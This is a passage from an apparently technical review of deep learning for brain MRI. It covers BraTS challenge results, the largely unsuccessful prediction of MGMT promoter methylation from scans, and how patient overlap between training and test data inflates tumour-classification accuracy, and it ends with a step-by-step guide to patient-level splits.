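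More elaborate training methods have helped only a little so far. In *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*, Zan Grande, Alves and colleagues (2026) used one network to label some of the 1,138 unlabelled cases that the organisers also provide. They then trained a second network on the original labelled cases and the 803 most confident results. They also stretched and rescaled tumours in the training images to vary their shapes. Together these measures raised the average Dice on the validation cases from 81.2 to 82.4 percent. The standard nnU-Net of Kirscher and colleagues reached 83.2 percent without either. Zan Grande, Alves and colleagues warn that scores on parts of the training data do not estimate performance on the official validation set. Their first network scored 89.8 percent on parts of the training data and 81.4 percent on the validation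 set.

*Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2023 and 2024 BraTS-Africa competitions, which used scans from 115 adults with diffuse glioma. Nine teams qualified in 2023 and six in 2024. The six best methods of 2024 had a Dice score 9.4 percent higher than those of 2023 and a Hausdorff distance 57 percent lower. This is clear progress, but the teams developed their programs for this population. The results do not show how much worse an unchanged program from elsewhere would perform on African scans, which a hospital there would need to know before adopting one.

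These tests all measure how well programs outline tumours on scans the organisers had already prepared. The 0.075 drop in Dice shows that a program can perform worse on new patients even when the four sequences, the template and the voxel size stay the same. It cannot be converted into a drop in accuracy for a classifier of grade or tumour type.

### The tasks of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition had twelve tasks. Seven were on segmentation: gliomas before and after treatment, meningiomas before treatment, meningiomas before radiotherapy, metastases, gliomas in sub-Saharan Africa, children's tumours, and generalisation across tumours. The other five were enlarging training data, synthesising missing sequences, replacing tumours with artificial healthy tissue (inpainting), analysing tissue under the microscope, and predicting a tumour's response during therapy. For several tasks, more than one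 expert independently outlined some of the test cases, so readers can compare a program's disagreement with an expert to the disagreement among experts. Earlier editions did not allow this comparison.

BrainWorks' *The Brain Abnormality Workshop* (2026) lists five challenges for 2026: segmentation of metastases, segmentation of children's tumours, generalisation across tumours, pathology and inpainting. None involves diagnosis from an MRI scan, as the pathology challenge uses images of tissue. The closest the competition has come to this was in 2021, when RSNA's *Brain Tumor AI Challenge (2021)* included a task on predicting a gene marker from the scans.

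Researchers who want to test diagnosis on BraTS data still have to build the task themselves, though the newer editions include more tumour types. Bouget and colleagues combined BraTS scans with a private collection from several hospitals and selected 500 contrast-enhanced T1 volumes each of glioblastoma, meningioma and metastasis. In five-fold cross-validation, which is an internal test, their three-dimensional CNN identified the type with a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The classes differ from those of the Kaggle and Figshare collections, which include pituitary tumours instead of metastases. Glioblastomas and metastases can look very similar on a contrast-enhanced scan because both often form a bright ring around dead tissue, whereas a pituitary tumour can almost be identified by its position alone.

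## Testing whether the scan contains the answer: the MGMT gene marker

A network can learn to predict a label from a scan only if the scan contains information about that label. This is a safe assumption for tumour type, which radiologists identify from the same images every day, but much less safe for a chemical change in the tumour's DNA. The only official BraTS task that required classification from MRI, held in 2021, was to predict such a change, called MGMT promoter methylation. Research groups had already published accuracies of up to 95 percent. In the challenge, the best of more than 1,500 teams had an AUC of 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

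### What the marker is and how laboratories measure it

MGMT (O6-methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase) is a DNA repair enzyme. Temozolomide, the standard chemotherapy for glioblastoma, kills tumour cells by attaching small chemical groups to their DNA, and MGMT removes these groups. If the promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches the MGMT gene on, is methylated (carries methyl groups), the cell makes less of the enzyme and the drug does more damage to the tumour. Oulia, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, cite a trial in which patients with a methylated promoter had a median survival of 21.7 months with radiotherapy and temozolomide, against 15.3 months with radiotherapy alone.

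*MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection* (Robinet, Siegfried and colleagues, 2023) reports that the MGMT result matters most for elderly patients and after a relapse. Surgeons often do not operate again on a tumour that has come back, so its current MGMT status usually remains unknown. A reliable prediction from MRI would provide this missing information.

Laboratories currently determine MGMT methylation from tumour tissue. They treat the DNA with bisulfite, which alters unmethylated cytosine (one of the four DNA bases) and leaves methylated cytosine intact, so that sequencing shows which positions carried a methyl group. The hospitals that supplied the BraTS labels did not all use the same method. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) describes two procedures.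 One averages methylation over eight neighbouring positions and counts more than 10 percent as positive. The other examines 17 positions and counts a tumour as positive if 2 percent or more of them are methylated. Taken literally, a single methylated position is enough, since 1/17 is 5.9 percent. Because methods and cut-offs differed, the organisers released only a yes-or-no label.

### The 2021 challenge

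The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran the task with the American Society of Neuroradiology (ASNR) and MICCAI on Kaggle. Teams received the four standard sequences and MGMT labels for 585 patients, 307 methylated and 278 unmethylated. The organisers ranked programs by AUC on a hidden test set. Baid and colleagues warn that AUC has no straightforward clinical meaning and does not guarantee that a program's probabilities are correct.

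Kaggle's public leaderboard scores entries on one part of the test data during the competition, and its private leaderboard scores them on the rest and decides the prizes. Public scores tend to be inflated, as they are on the BraTS validation website. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* reports an extreme case from a contest on predicting human papillomavirus status in cancer patients. The team that led the public leaderboard with an AUC of 1.0 came last on the private one, with 0.52.

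Oulia and colleagues report that Tunisia.ai, the winning team in the MGMT task, had an AUC of 0.622 on the private leaderboard. Its network was a small three-dimensional CNN trained only on contrast-enhanced T1 scans. Given a random pair of patients, one with a methylated tumour and one without, the network assigns the higher probability of methylation to the correct patient about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

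Even that small margin may be partly luck, because it comes from the best of so many results. If all 570 test patients in the segmentation task had also had an MGMT label, and 1,500 teams had submitted random numbers, the best team would on average have had an AUC of about 0.58. With fewer labelled patients, that AUC would have been higher.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the winning solution on 400 patients from Seoul National University Hospital in *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, and their results support this suspicion. The winner's AUC was 0.562, about two standard errors above guessing, and the second-placed solution's was 0.512. The published precision and recall imply that the winner classified about 220 of the 400 patients as methylated and was right about 118 of them, or 54 percent. Since 49 percent of all the patients were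 methylated, a positive result gave a doctor almost no new information.

### Why earlier accuracies were higher

Kim and colleagues list seven earlier studies with 59 to 262 patients each and accuracies from 62 to 94.7 percent. Two used the same public archive, but Han and Kamdar reported 62 percent on their test data and Yogananda and colleagues reported 94.7 percent in three-fold cross-validation. Two others each used 59 patients from one cancer centre and reported 71 and 87.7 percent. These gaps are more likely to come from differences in analysis or testing than from differences between patients.

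Han and Kamdar included only grade 4 tumours, while Yogananda and colleagues included grades 2 to 4. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, a systematic review, found that predictions were less accurate in grade 4 tumours alone. Methylation rates differ between grades, so a program can gain accuracy on a mixed group by recognising the grade. The review also found higher scores in studies without external validation.

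Nobody has reproduced the 94.7 percent result. Robinet and colleagues tried and failed, and Yogananda and colleagues had not published their code. *mpMRI‐based MGMT methylation status prediction for glioblastoma through off‐the‐shelf deep features* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2025) lists an AUC of 0.580 on the challenge data for a method by Yogananda's group.

Another high accuracy, 94.9 percent, came from a network that Korfiatis and colleagues trained on scans from the Mayo Clinic. It classified single slices, and Robinet and colleagues point out that about 78 percent of them contained no tumour. A network that recognised all of those and guessed the MGMT status of the rest at random would be right on about 89 percent of slices without detecting any sign of MGMT status.

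Some papers also report high accuracies on the challenge's own data. Alzahrani and Omar (2024) report 85.48 percent, with a sensitivity of 80.64 percent and a specificity of 90.32 percent. These figures fit a test on 62 cases in which the network classified 25 of 31 methylated and 28 of 31 unmethylated tumours correctly. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 53 out of 62 runs from 75 to 92 percent, so chance does not explain the gap between this result and the challenge results. Overlap between training and test data could explain it, and so could choosing the network by its test score.

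### Hundreds of networks on the same patients

After the challenge, several groups tested whether any network could do better. Saeed, Hardan and colleagues (2022), in *Is it Possible to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation*, tried CNNs and transformers and concluded that there seems to be no connection between the scans and the marker. Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues (2023), in *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?*, ran a much larger evaluation, testing 35 combinations of network and MRI sequence with five-fold cross-validation. They used the scans prepared for the segmentation task to rule out errors in their own preparation of the classification files. Mean AUCs ranged from 0.536 to 0.631, and deeper networks did no better than shallow ones. Pretraining on other images and cropping to the tumour did not help either.

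To find out why, Saeed and colleagues examined the training loss, which for a two-class network is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that always answers 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss of their networks stayed at about 0.7 after many rounds of training, and most predicted probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6. Maps of the image regions that influenced the output showed that the network often located the tumour and still gave the wrong answer. As a control, they trained the same small CNN to tell benign from malignant nodules in lung scans. Its loss fell to 0.31 and its mean AUC was 0.856, so the network and training procedure could learn a medical label when the images contained the information needed to predict it.

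These results do not quite rule out a connection between the scan and MGMT status. Of the 175 folds, 173 had an AUC above 0.5, whereas a network with no information would fall below 0.5 about half the time. The folds are not independent, since every network saw the same patients, but something raised the scores slightly. The cause may be a weak MGMT signal in the scans, a link between label and hospital, or a choice of settings that favoured the validation patients.

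Kim and colleagues trained 420 networks, covering four CNN designs, seven combinations of MRI sequences and three arrangements of the BraTS and Seoul data, with five random starting points for each. In 60 percent of them, the test AUC did not differ significantly from 0.5, the level expected by chance. Among networks trained on BraTS and tested on Seoul, the best design had a mean AUC of 0.516. Its five runs differed only in their random starting point, but their AUCs ranged from 0.470 to 0.572, so reporting only the highest would have suggested modest success.

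In the most recent search of this kind, Oulia and colleagues tested 1,380 configurations of VGG-16, varying the sequences, viewing planes, number of slices and way of combining sequences. The best configuration had an AUC of 0.642 in cross-validation but 0.553 on the 20 percent of patients they had set aside before the search. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, but picking the highest of 1,380 scores also inflates the cross-validation score.

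Other designs have scored in the same range. Mohamed, Rabea and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Tumor Radiogenomic Classification*, report 0.60 for a three-dimensional transformer and 0.617 for a CNN.

### Two attempts at external validation, and the contrast with IDH

Chen and colleagues (2025) treated each scan as a video, with one slice per frame, and passed it through networks trained to recognise human actions in film clips. A smaller network then combined the features from all four sequences and from the difference between the two T1 scans. In repeated five-fold cross-validation on the 585 challenge patients, the method had a mean AUC of 0.666, against 0.549 to 0.632 for the earlier methods in their comparison.

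Chen and colleagues' external test gave an AUC of 0.624. It used a collection from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which has 328 patients with a known MGMT status. They rightly removed the 247 who were already in the challenge data, leaving 81. This is not external validation in the strict sense, because UCSF also supplied 42 percent of the training cases. With 81 patients, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.065, so 0.624 is less than two standard errors above guessing. The paper reports a smaller error, 0.022, but this measures variation between training runs and does not account for the small number of patients.

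Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026), in *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model*, predicted both MGMT and mutations in the IDH genes, which separate glioblastoma from slower-growing gliomas. They trained on pre-surgery scans from UCSF and the University of Pennsylvania. For MGMT they ran 500 trials with different settings and combined four networks that did well on the validation patients. The AUC was 0.81 on the validation patients, 0.68 on the internal test patients (95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.88) and 0.57 on an external collection of 482 patients (0.52 to 0.63).

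The validation score is weak evidence because it comes from only 31 patients. If 500 programs guessed at random on 31 patients, the best would be expected to have an AUC of about 0.8. The combined network classified 264 of the 482 external patients correctly, or 54.8 percent, less than the 61.2 percent it would have reached by always answering "unmethylated".

Every external scan was taken after treatment, so the images showed surgical cavities, blood and radiation effects that the training scans lacked. The drop from 0.68 to 0.57 therefore combines the effects of a different hospital and a treated brain. But the IDH networks faced the same change, and their AUC was 0.77 on 558 patients from that collection, down from 0.94 on the internal test. The external scans evidently still contained usable information about a label that affects the tumour's appearance.

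Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that predicted IDH status with 87 to 92 percent accuracy from standard sequences. They argue that genetic features such as IDH affect how a glioma looks far more than MGMT methylation does. This is plausible, because a tumour with an IDH mutation is a different disease with a different growth pattern. The IDH figures also need checking. In the external collection, always answering "no mutation" would be right for 83 percent of patients. In the training data, Christodoulou and colleagues count 112 mutated tumours among 226 Pennsylvania patients, which is odd because that collection consists of newly diagnosed glioblastomas, in which the mutation is rare.

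Their patient counts also suggest a possible source of the small MGMT signal. In the UCSF data, 199 of 312 patients (64 percent) were methylated, compared with 80 of 232 (34 percent) in the Pennsylvania data. A program that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.64 on the two datasets combined. If the 247 UCSF patients in the challenge data were methylated at the same rate, calling them methylated and everyone else unmethylated would give an AUC of about 0.60. The counts do not show whether networks can tell the hospitals apart after the BraTS preparation, but an AUC of 0.60 on pooled data does not have to come from the tumour.

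### What could hide a real signal

Kim and colleagues do not call the prediction impossible, and some groups still expect a usable signal. Radiologists have described nodular enhancement and compact swelling in methylated tumours, and thick enhancement and spreading swelling in unmethylated ones. Other studies found no difference between the two in any standard feature. Kim and colleagues suggest adding scans that measure water movement or blood flow in the tissue, which the challenge data do not include.

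Lizzi, Saponaro and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma*, tried maps of water movement on the Pennsylvania collection, with results barely above chance. They got better results with corrected tumour outlines. For 55 patients who had both automatic outlines and versions corrected by clinicians, a classifier using the brightness and texture of the whole tumour had an AUC of 0.77 with the corrected outlines and 0.47 with the automatic ones. Correcting the outlines deserves a larger test, because this one used only about eight patients (15 percent of the 55). If three of them had methylated tumours, the AUC was calculated from 15 pairs of one methylated and one unmethylated tumour, and a change in the ranking of a single pair would move it by 0.07.

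Errors in the tissue labels are another possible explanation. Methylation may vary within a tumour, but a biopsy samples only one spot. The laboratories also used different cut-offs, which may partly explain why 64 percent of tumours were methylated at UCSF and 34 percent in Pennsylvania, although the mix of patients may differ too. With a 10 percent cut-off, tumours with 9.9 and 10.1 percent methylation get opposite labels despite being practically identical.

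Wrong labels in the test data lower a network's measured AUC, but they cannot make a good predictor score as low as those tested so far. If a fraction *e* of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong at random, a network with a true AUC of *A* will have a measured AUC of 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5). With 15 percent of labels wrong, a perfect network would still score 0.85, and a measured 0.62 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.67. For a perfect network to score only 0.62, 38 percent of the labels would have to be wrong. Label errors in the training data, however, may have made the marker harder to learn.

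Robinet and colleagues tested the cut-off explanation directly. They trained the challenge winner's type of network on the challenge data and applied it to 98 patients from Toulouse whose exact methylation percentage they knew. Of these, 40 had no methylation, and the other 58 ranged from 8.4 to 85.4 percent, with a mean of 41. If borderline cases were the problem, the network should have done better on patients far from the 10 percent cut-off, but it did not. The network was still trained on the challenge's yes-or-no labels, so the test rules out the cut-off as a problem only in scoring, not in training.

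In the Seoul data, patients with methylated tumours went a median of 974 days before their disease progressed, against 396 days for the others. This is further evidence that the tissue test measures something real, since labels that were mostly noise would not predict progression this well. Yet networks trained on Seoul scans did no better than those trained on BraTS.

### Running the check

The first step is to compare the score that guided development with the score on patients who played no part in it.

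| Model | Earlier AUC | Later AUC | Patients in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | 0.622, hidden test set | 0.562 | 400 from Seoul |
| Oulia and colleagues | 0.642, cross-validation | 0.553 | about 116 set aside from the same data |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.666, cross-validation | 0.624 | 81 from a hospital that also supplied training data |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 0.81, validation | 0.57 | 482 scanned after treatment |

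A drop in accuracy on new patients does not by itself prove that MGMT status can't be read from the scan, because a change of scanners or patients also lowers accuracy. Predicting a second label that is known to be visible, such as IDH mutation status, from the same scans helps to separate these explanations. If accuracy holds up on new patients for IDH but not for MGMT, image quality is probably not the cause.

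The second step is to measure what the whole procedure scores when there is nothing to learn. Researchers shuffle the labels among the patients many times, keeping one label for all of a patient's slices. After each shuffle, they repeat everything they did with the real labels, including the search for settings and the choice of the best network. If four of 99 shuffles match or beat the real score, the probability of a result at least that good by chance is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5 percent. Shuffling the labels only for the final training run would not account for the luck of choosing among hundreds of configurations.

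Networks trained on shuffled labels should average an AUC of 0.5 on test patients. If they score clearly higher, information about the test patients has reached the training data. Yagis and colleagues used random labels in this way to expose patient overlap. When the data come from several hospitals, researchers also need to run a second version of the test, shuffling labels only within each hospital. This removes any link between label and tumour but keeps the link between label and hospital. If an MGMT network still scored 0.60, it would be recognising the hospital.

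The same test works for tumour type. On the three-class Figshare slices, a network trained on shuffled labels should have a balanced accuracy of about 33 percent on new patients. A much higher figure would cast doubt on a 96 percent result from the same procedure.

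## Checking that no patient is in both training and test data

When an image-level split puts slices from one patient in both the training and the test data, a network can label a test slice correctly by recognising the patient. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, using eight slices from each of 200 people's scans in OASIS, a public collection for research on Alzheimer's disease. They gave each person a random label, "patient" or "healthy", so the scans contained no information about the labels. With a patient-level split, three CNNs labelled 49 to 53 percent of the test slices correctly, about what guessing would achieve. With an image-level split, the same networks scored 94 to 96 percent.

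### Why slices from one patient give the label away

All eight slices of a person have the same label. If most of them are in the training data, a network can link that label to the shape of the person's skull, the folds of the brain or the brightness of the scan. The remaining slices have the same features, so the network classifies them correctly without having learned anything about the disease.

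Splitting the Figshare tumour slices by image can also put the same patient in both training and test data. There are about 13 slices per patient, and neighbouring slices are only 7 millimetres apart, so they look nearly the same. Each patient has only one type of tumour, so the patient's identity determines the label. In five-fold cross-validation split by image, if one of a patient's 13 slices is in the test data, on average about ten of the other twelve are in the training data.

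Removing identical images does not stop slices from one patient ending up in both training and test data. Li and Oluwadare compared the pixels of all 3,064 Figshare slices and found no identical images, but their search for similar pairs found neighbouring slices of the same patient that looked very much alike.

Yagis and colleagues also compared the two kinds of split using real diagnoses. The table gives the range of test accuracies, in percent, across their three networks.

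| Task | People | Patient-level split | Image-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, OASIS | 200 | 66–69 | 94–99 |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | 200 | 66–70 | 95–97 |
| Alzheimer's disease, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54–57 | 99 |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 200 | 47–48 | 94–96 |
| Parkinson's disease, one Italian hospital | 34 | 43–54 | 93–98 |
| Random labels, OASIS | 200 | 49–53 | 94–96 |

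For Parkinson's disease, the networks did no better than guessing on new people, yet the image-level split gave them accuracies in the nineties. A high accuracy from an image-level split is therefore almost no evidence that the disease is visible in the scan. Small datasets widen the gap. When Yagis and colleagues cut the Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34, accuracy on new people fell while the image-level accuracy rose.

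Hon and Khan reported 96.25 percent accuracy for Alzheimer's disease, one of the results that prompted the study by Yagis and colleagues. Hon and Khan's code shows that they split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues tested similar networks on the same 200 people and got accuracies of 94 and 97 percent when they split the data by slice, and 66 percent when they split it by patient.

The size of these gaps does not apply to tumours. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks overfitted, reaching nearly 100 percent on the training data in many runs, and that better training might have raised the patient-level scores. A tumour is also much easier to see on a slice than early Alzheimer's disease. A network that recognises the patient reaches about 95 percent accuracy or more whatever the task, so the inflation is roughly the difference between that level and its accuracy on new patients.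 That difference is much smaller for tumour type.

The same pattern appears in heart MRI. *More slices, less truth* reports that papers with randomly chosen test images usually have accuracies above 95 percent, compared with 60 to 90 percent for papers that test on separate patients. The papers cover different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

### The same CNN with both kinds of split

In *Classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Badža and Barjaktarović compared image-level and patient-level splits of the Figshare slices. They used a small CNN of their own design, with four convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units. They ran ten-fold cross-validation with each split, on both the original dataset and an augmented one (enlarged with altered copies of its images).

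| Dataset | Image-level accuracy | Patient-level accuracy | Errors per 1,000 slices, image-level | Errors per 1,000 slices, patient-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.40% | 84.45% | 46 | 156 |
| Augmented | 96.56% | 88.48% | 34 | 115 |

The drop of 8 to 11 percentage points more than triples the error rate. Image-level scores also understate the benefit of augmentation, which raised accuracy by 4.0 points on new patients but by only 1.2 points with the image-level split.

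Badža and Barjaktarović also tested the network on a single split that held out 20 percent of the data. When they split by patient, accuracy was 90.39 percent on the original data and 91.84 percent on the augmented data, well above the ten-fold averages. A fifth of 233 patients is only about 47 people, so the result depends heavily on which patients are chosen. On the augmented data, average recall over the three tumour types was 82.18 percent, almost ten points below the accuracy. Cross-validation is safer for a dataset of this size because every patient is in the test data at some point.

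The paper gives all these figures, and its abstract describes the patient-level runs as the test of generalisation. But the abstract presents the image-level figure of 96.56 percent as the best result, and this is the one that others repeat. *Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning Model for Brain Tumors Classification* (Bulla, Anantha and Peram, 2020) summarises the study with that figure alone.

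### Four pretrained networks on matched folds

Larger networks with ImageNet weights might depend less on patient overlap. Li and Oluwadare tested this in November 2026 with ResNet50, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121. For the patient-level split they used the Figshare dataset's own five folds, which contain 45 to 48 patients each. For the image-level split they drew five new folds at random, matching each to one of the original folds in its number of slices of each tumour type. Of the 233 patients, 224 had slices in more than one of the random folds.

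They trained every network for ten passes through the data with the same settings and scored its final state, so no test score influenced the choice of a network. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last two columns give how many of the 3,064 slices each network got wrong, calculated from their confusion matrices.

| Network | Patient-level | Image-level | Difference in points (95% interval) | Errors, patient-level | Errors, image-level |
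|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.86 | 98.16 | 4.30 (2.37 to 6.73) | 164 | 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.46 | 97.08 | 4.62 (2.80 to 6.85) | 196 | 72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.52 | 96.72 | 4.20 (2.38 to 6.31) | 192 | 81 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.56 | 97.74 | 3.18 (1.43 to 5.28) | 143 | 54 |

All four networks were less accurate on new patients, by 3.2 to 4.6 points, and made 2.4 to 3.6 times as many errors. Badža and Barjaktarović's network lost more accuracy than these did, so there is no fixed number of points to subtract from an image-level accuracy. The networks also appeared better calibrated under the image-level split.

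The intervals come from a patient bootstrap. Li and Oluwadare drew patients at random with replacement, kept all slices of each patient they drew, and recalculated the difference between the two splits. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Drawing single slices instead would treat 13 similar pictures of one tumour as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

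Recall fell most for meningiomas. ResNet50 recognised 677 of the 708 meningioma slices (a recall of 0.96) with the image-level split but only 624 (0.88) with the patient-level split. Glioma recall fell only from 0.99 to 0.96.

To check whether the result depended on how the data happened to be split, Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They made three new pairs of splits and also retrained on the original splits from two new random starting points, for a total of 100 more runs. The difference between the image-level and patient-level splits stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points. In the original runs, ResNet50 did better with the image-level split and DenseNet121 with the patient-level one, but this reversal did not recur. The two networks are too close for one image-level test to show which is better.

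Even the patient-level scores may be slightly too high, because the 233 identifiers may not stand for 233 people. Some glioma identifiers begin with "MR" and end in a letter. Ignoring the final letter merges 42 of these into 18 groups, which would leave 209 patients. Sixteen of the groups, with 734 slices, have identifiers in more than one of the original folds. If each group is one person, half of the glioma slices belong to patients who appear in both training and test data, which the split was meant to prevent.

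Jun Cheng, who published the dataset, advised Li and Oluwadare to treat the identifiers as different people but did not explain the letters, and the original hospital files were not available. Leaving out the 734 slices with doubtful identifiers when scoring ResNet50 widened the gap between the splits from 4.3 to 5.0 points, which suggests that these identifiers did not create the gap. But all the excluded slices show gliomas, so leaving them out also changed the mix of tumours. Li and Oluwadare did not retrain any network with the groups kept together.

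### Separating patient overlap from other differences

The two splits differ in which slices the networks train on as well as in patient overlap, so Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment that kept the test slices the same. They took two of the patient-level folds and reserved some slices of each patient for testing. They then added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices from other patients with the same type of tumour. They used ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with two random starting points, and varied the share of test patients whose other slices they could add (25, 50, 75 and 100 percent).

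The results were mixed. With all eligible patients included, adding their own slices instead of other people's changed balanced accuracy as follows.

| Network | Fold | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2 | 5.9 (2.6 to 10.4) |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.5) |
| DenseNet121 | 2 | 4.5 (0.7 to 9.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 4 | 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.4) |

Only the ResNet50 result in fold 2 remained significant after correction for five tests. Among the patients whose slices they had added, Li and Oluwadare found a gain in all 16 combinations of network, fold and share, but these combinations overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

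The gain also showed no sign of growing with the share of patients included (slope −1.0 points, interval −7.3 to 3.1). This is weak evidence against an effect of overlap, because the slope is based only on patients whose own slices were in the training data, and those patients should benefit about equally however many other patients are included.

The experiment cannot show what the networks learned from the added slices. Slices from one patient share a brain, a tumour position, a scanner and a scanning session, and tests with masked images did not show which of these the networks used. The choice of split does not depend on the answer, because a network used in a hospital will have none of this information about a new patient.

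A second study, *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026), found that a simulated quantum circuit did not improve a tumour classifier. It trained the same networks on the same images from the four-class Kaggle composite under two forms of five-fold cross-validation. One kept detected copies of an image in the same fold, and the other also kept each known patient's images in the same fold, so the comparison isolates the effect of patient overlap.

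The fine-tuned networks lost 3.3 to 3.6 points of accuracy under the stricter rule. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.6 points on images whose only link to the earlier training data was a shared patient. On images with no such link, changes ranged from a 1.7-point gain to a 1.2-point loss, and every interval included zero. Because the loss occurred where there had been overlap, it is unlikely to be a general effect of reshuffling the training data.

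Duong and colleagues had earlier estimated the effect of overlap at less than half a point, but they have withdrawn that estimate. They had compared linked with unlinked images in the collection's official test part, without retraining the network. The two sets of images also came from different sources, and the search for copies had missed many. Measuring the effect requires retraining the network on data without the overlap.

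### High scores reported with a patient-level split

Some published accuracies on the Figshare slices are above 96 percent even though the researchers say they kept each patient's slices in the same set. The table compares these accuracies with the other patient-level results.

| Study | Method | Patient-level accuracy | Image-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Hand-designed features | 91.28% | not reported |
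| Badža and Barjaktarović | Small CNN, augmented data | 88.48% | 96.56% |
| *Optimizing Deep Learning for Brain Tumor Classification* | VGG-16, best of eight set-ups | 93.86% | not reported |
| Li and Oluwadare | Four pretrained CNNs | 93.6–95.3% | 97.4–98.5% |
| Deepak and Ameer | GoogLeNet features, separate classifiers | 98% | not reported |
| Bulla and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 99.82% | 99.10–99.32% |

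Deepak and Ameer (2019), in *Brain tumor classification using deep CNN features via transfer learning*, report a mean accuracy of 98 percent in patient-level five-fold cross-validation. They used GoogLeNet, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, to extract features from each slice, and passed these to separate classifiers. Their method misclassified about 61 slices, compared with 143 for the best network of Li and Oluwadare.

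Both groups worked with the same 233 patients, and balanced accuracy varied little across new folds in Li and Oluwadare's replications (standard deviation at most about 0.5 points), so a lucky split of the patients is an unlikely explanation. The method may be better suited to a small dataset than fine-tuning a whole network. The score would also be too high if the researchers had chosen classifiers or settings by their results on the test patients. Running the method on the published folds, with all choices made on separate validation patients, would show which explanation is right.

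If the 98 percent accuracy holds up, the three tumour types are easier to tell apart than the other studies suggest, and patient overlap can add at most two points to this method's accuracy. Image-level scores would still not be trustworthy, because Badža and Barjaktarović's network also scored above 96 percent at the image level but misclassified more than one in nine slices from new patients.

Bulla and colleagues' result is harder to believe. They used InceptionV3, another pretrained CNN, and their patient-level accuracy of 99.82 percent corresponds to five or six wrong slices out of 3,064. This accuracy is higher than their own image-level scores, although the image-level split makes the task easier.

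The kappa values that Bulla and colleagues report do not fit their accuracies. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). For the mix of tumours in this dataset, chance agreement is about 36 percent, so an accuracy of 99.82 percent should give a kappa of about 99.7 percent. They report 94.60 percent, which would match an accuracy of about 96.6 percent. Averaging over folds with very uneven mixes of tumours could explain part of this gap. But for a second patient-level run, on cropped images, they report an accuracy of 99.27 percent and a kappa of 99.70 percent, and kappa cannot be higher than accuracy.

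Such scores can result from mistakenly continuing to train the same network from one fold to the next instead of resetting its weights. By the last fold, the network has already trained on the patients it is tested on, even though each split is correct. Whether this happened here is unknown, but anyone writing a cross-validation program should check for it.

### How to make a patient-level split

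The procedure below uses the Figshare slices as an example and works for any dataset with patient identifiers.

1. Read the patient identifier of every image. In the Figshare files it is in a field named cjdata.PID. Count the distinct identifiers, which should come to 233. If some may belong to the same person, such as the glioma identifiers that differ only in a final letter, treat them as one patient. Merging two different people by mistake does little harm, whereas separating one person's slices can cause overlap.
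2. Make a table with one row per patient, giving the tumour type and the number of slices. Check that no patient has two types. According to Bulla and colleagues, the dataset has 82 patients with meningioma, 89 with glioma and 62 with pituitary tumours.
3. Assign patients to folds separately for each tumour type. With five folds, each should get 16 or 17 meningioma patients, 17 or 18 glioma patients and 12 or 13 pituitary patients, before any merging of identifiers. Spread the patients with many slices evenly, because folds with equal numbers of patients can still differ greatly in numbers of slices.
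4. Test that the folds have no patient in common. Count the distinct patients in each fold and add up the counts. In Li and Oluwadare's patient-level folds, the counts are 45, 46, 48, 47 and 47, which add up to 233. A total above the number of patients in the dataset means that at least one patient is in two folds.
5. For each test fold, set aside some of the remaining patients for validation. Duong and colleagues used one seventh of each training fold and kept patients and copies together there too. Use only these patients to choose settings and to decide when to stop training.
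6. Augment the images after the split, and calculate any averages for normalisation from the training patients alone. Otherwise, a rotated copy of a test image may end up in the training data.
7. Start from fresh weights for each fold and score the test patients once. Calculate intervals by drawing patients, not slices.
8. Publish the list of patients in each fold so that others can repeat the test.

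The Figshare download includes a list of five folds, and using it makes results easier to compare. The list does not name the files, so Li and Oluwadare had to assume that its entries follow the order of the file numbers. Under that assumption, no patient identifier appears in two folds, which would be very unlikely if the order were wrong.

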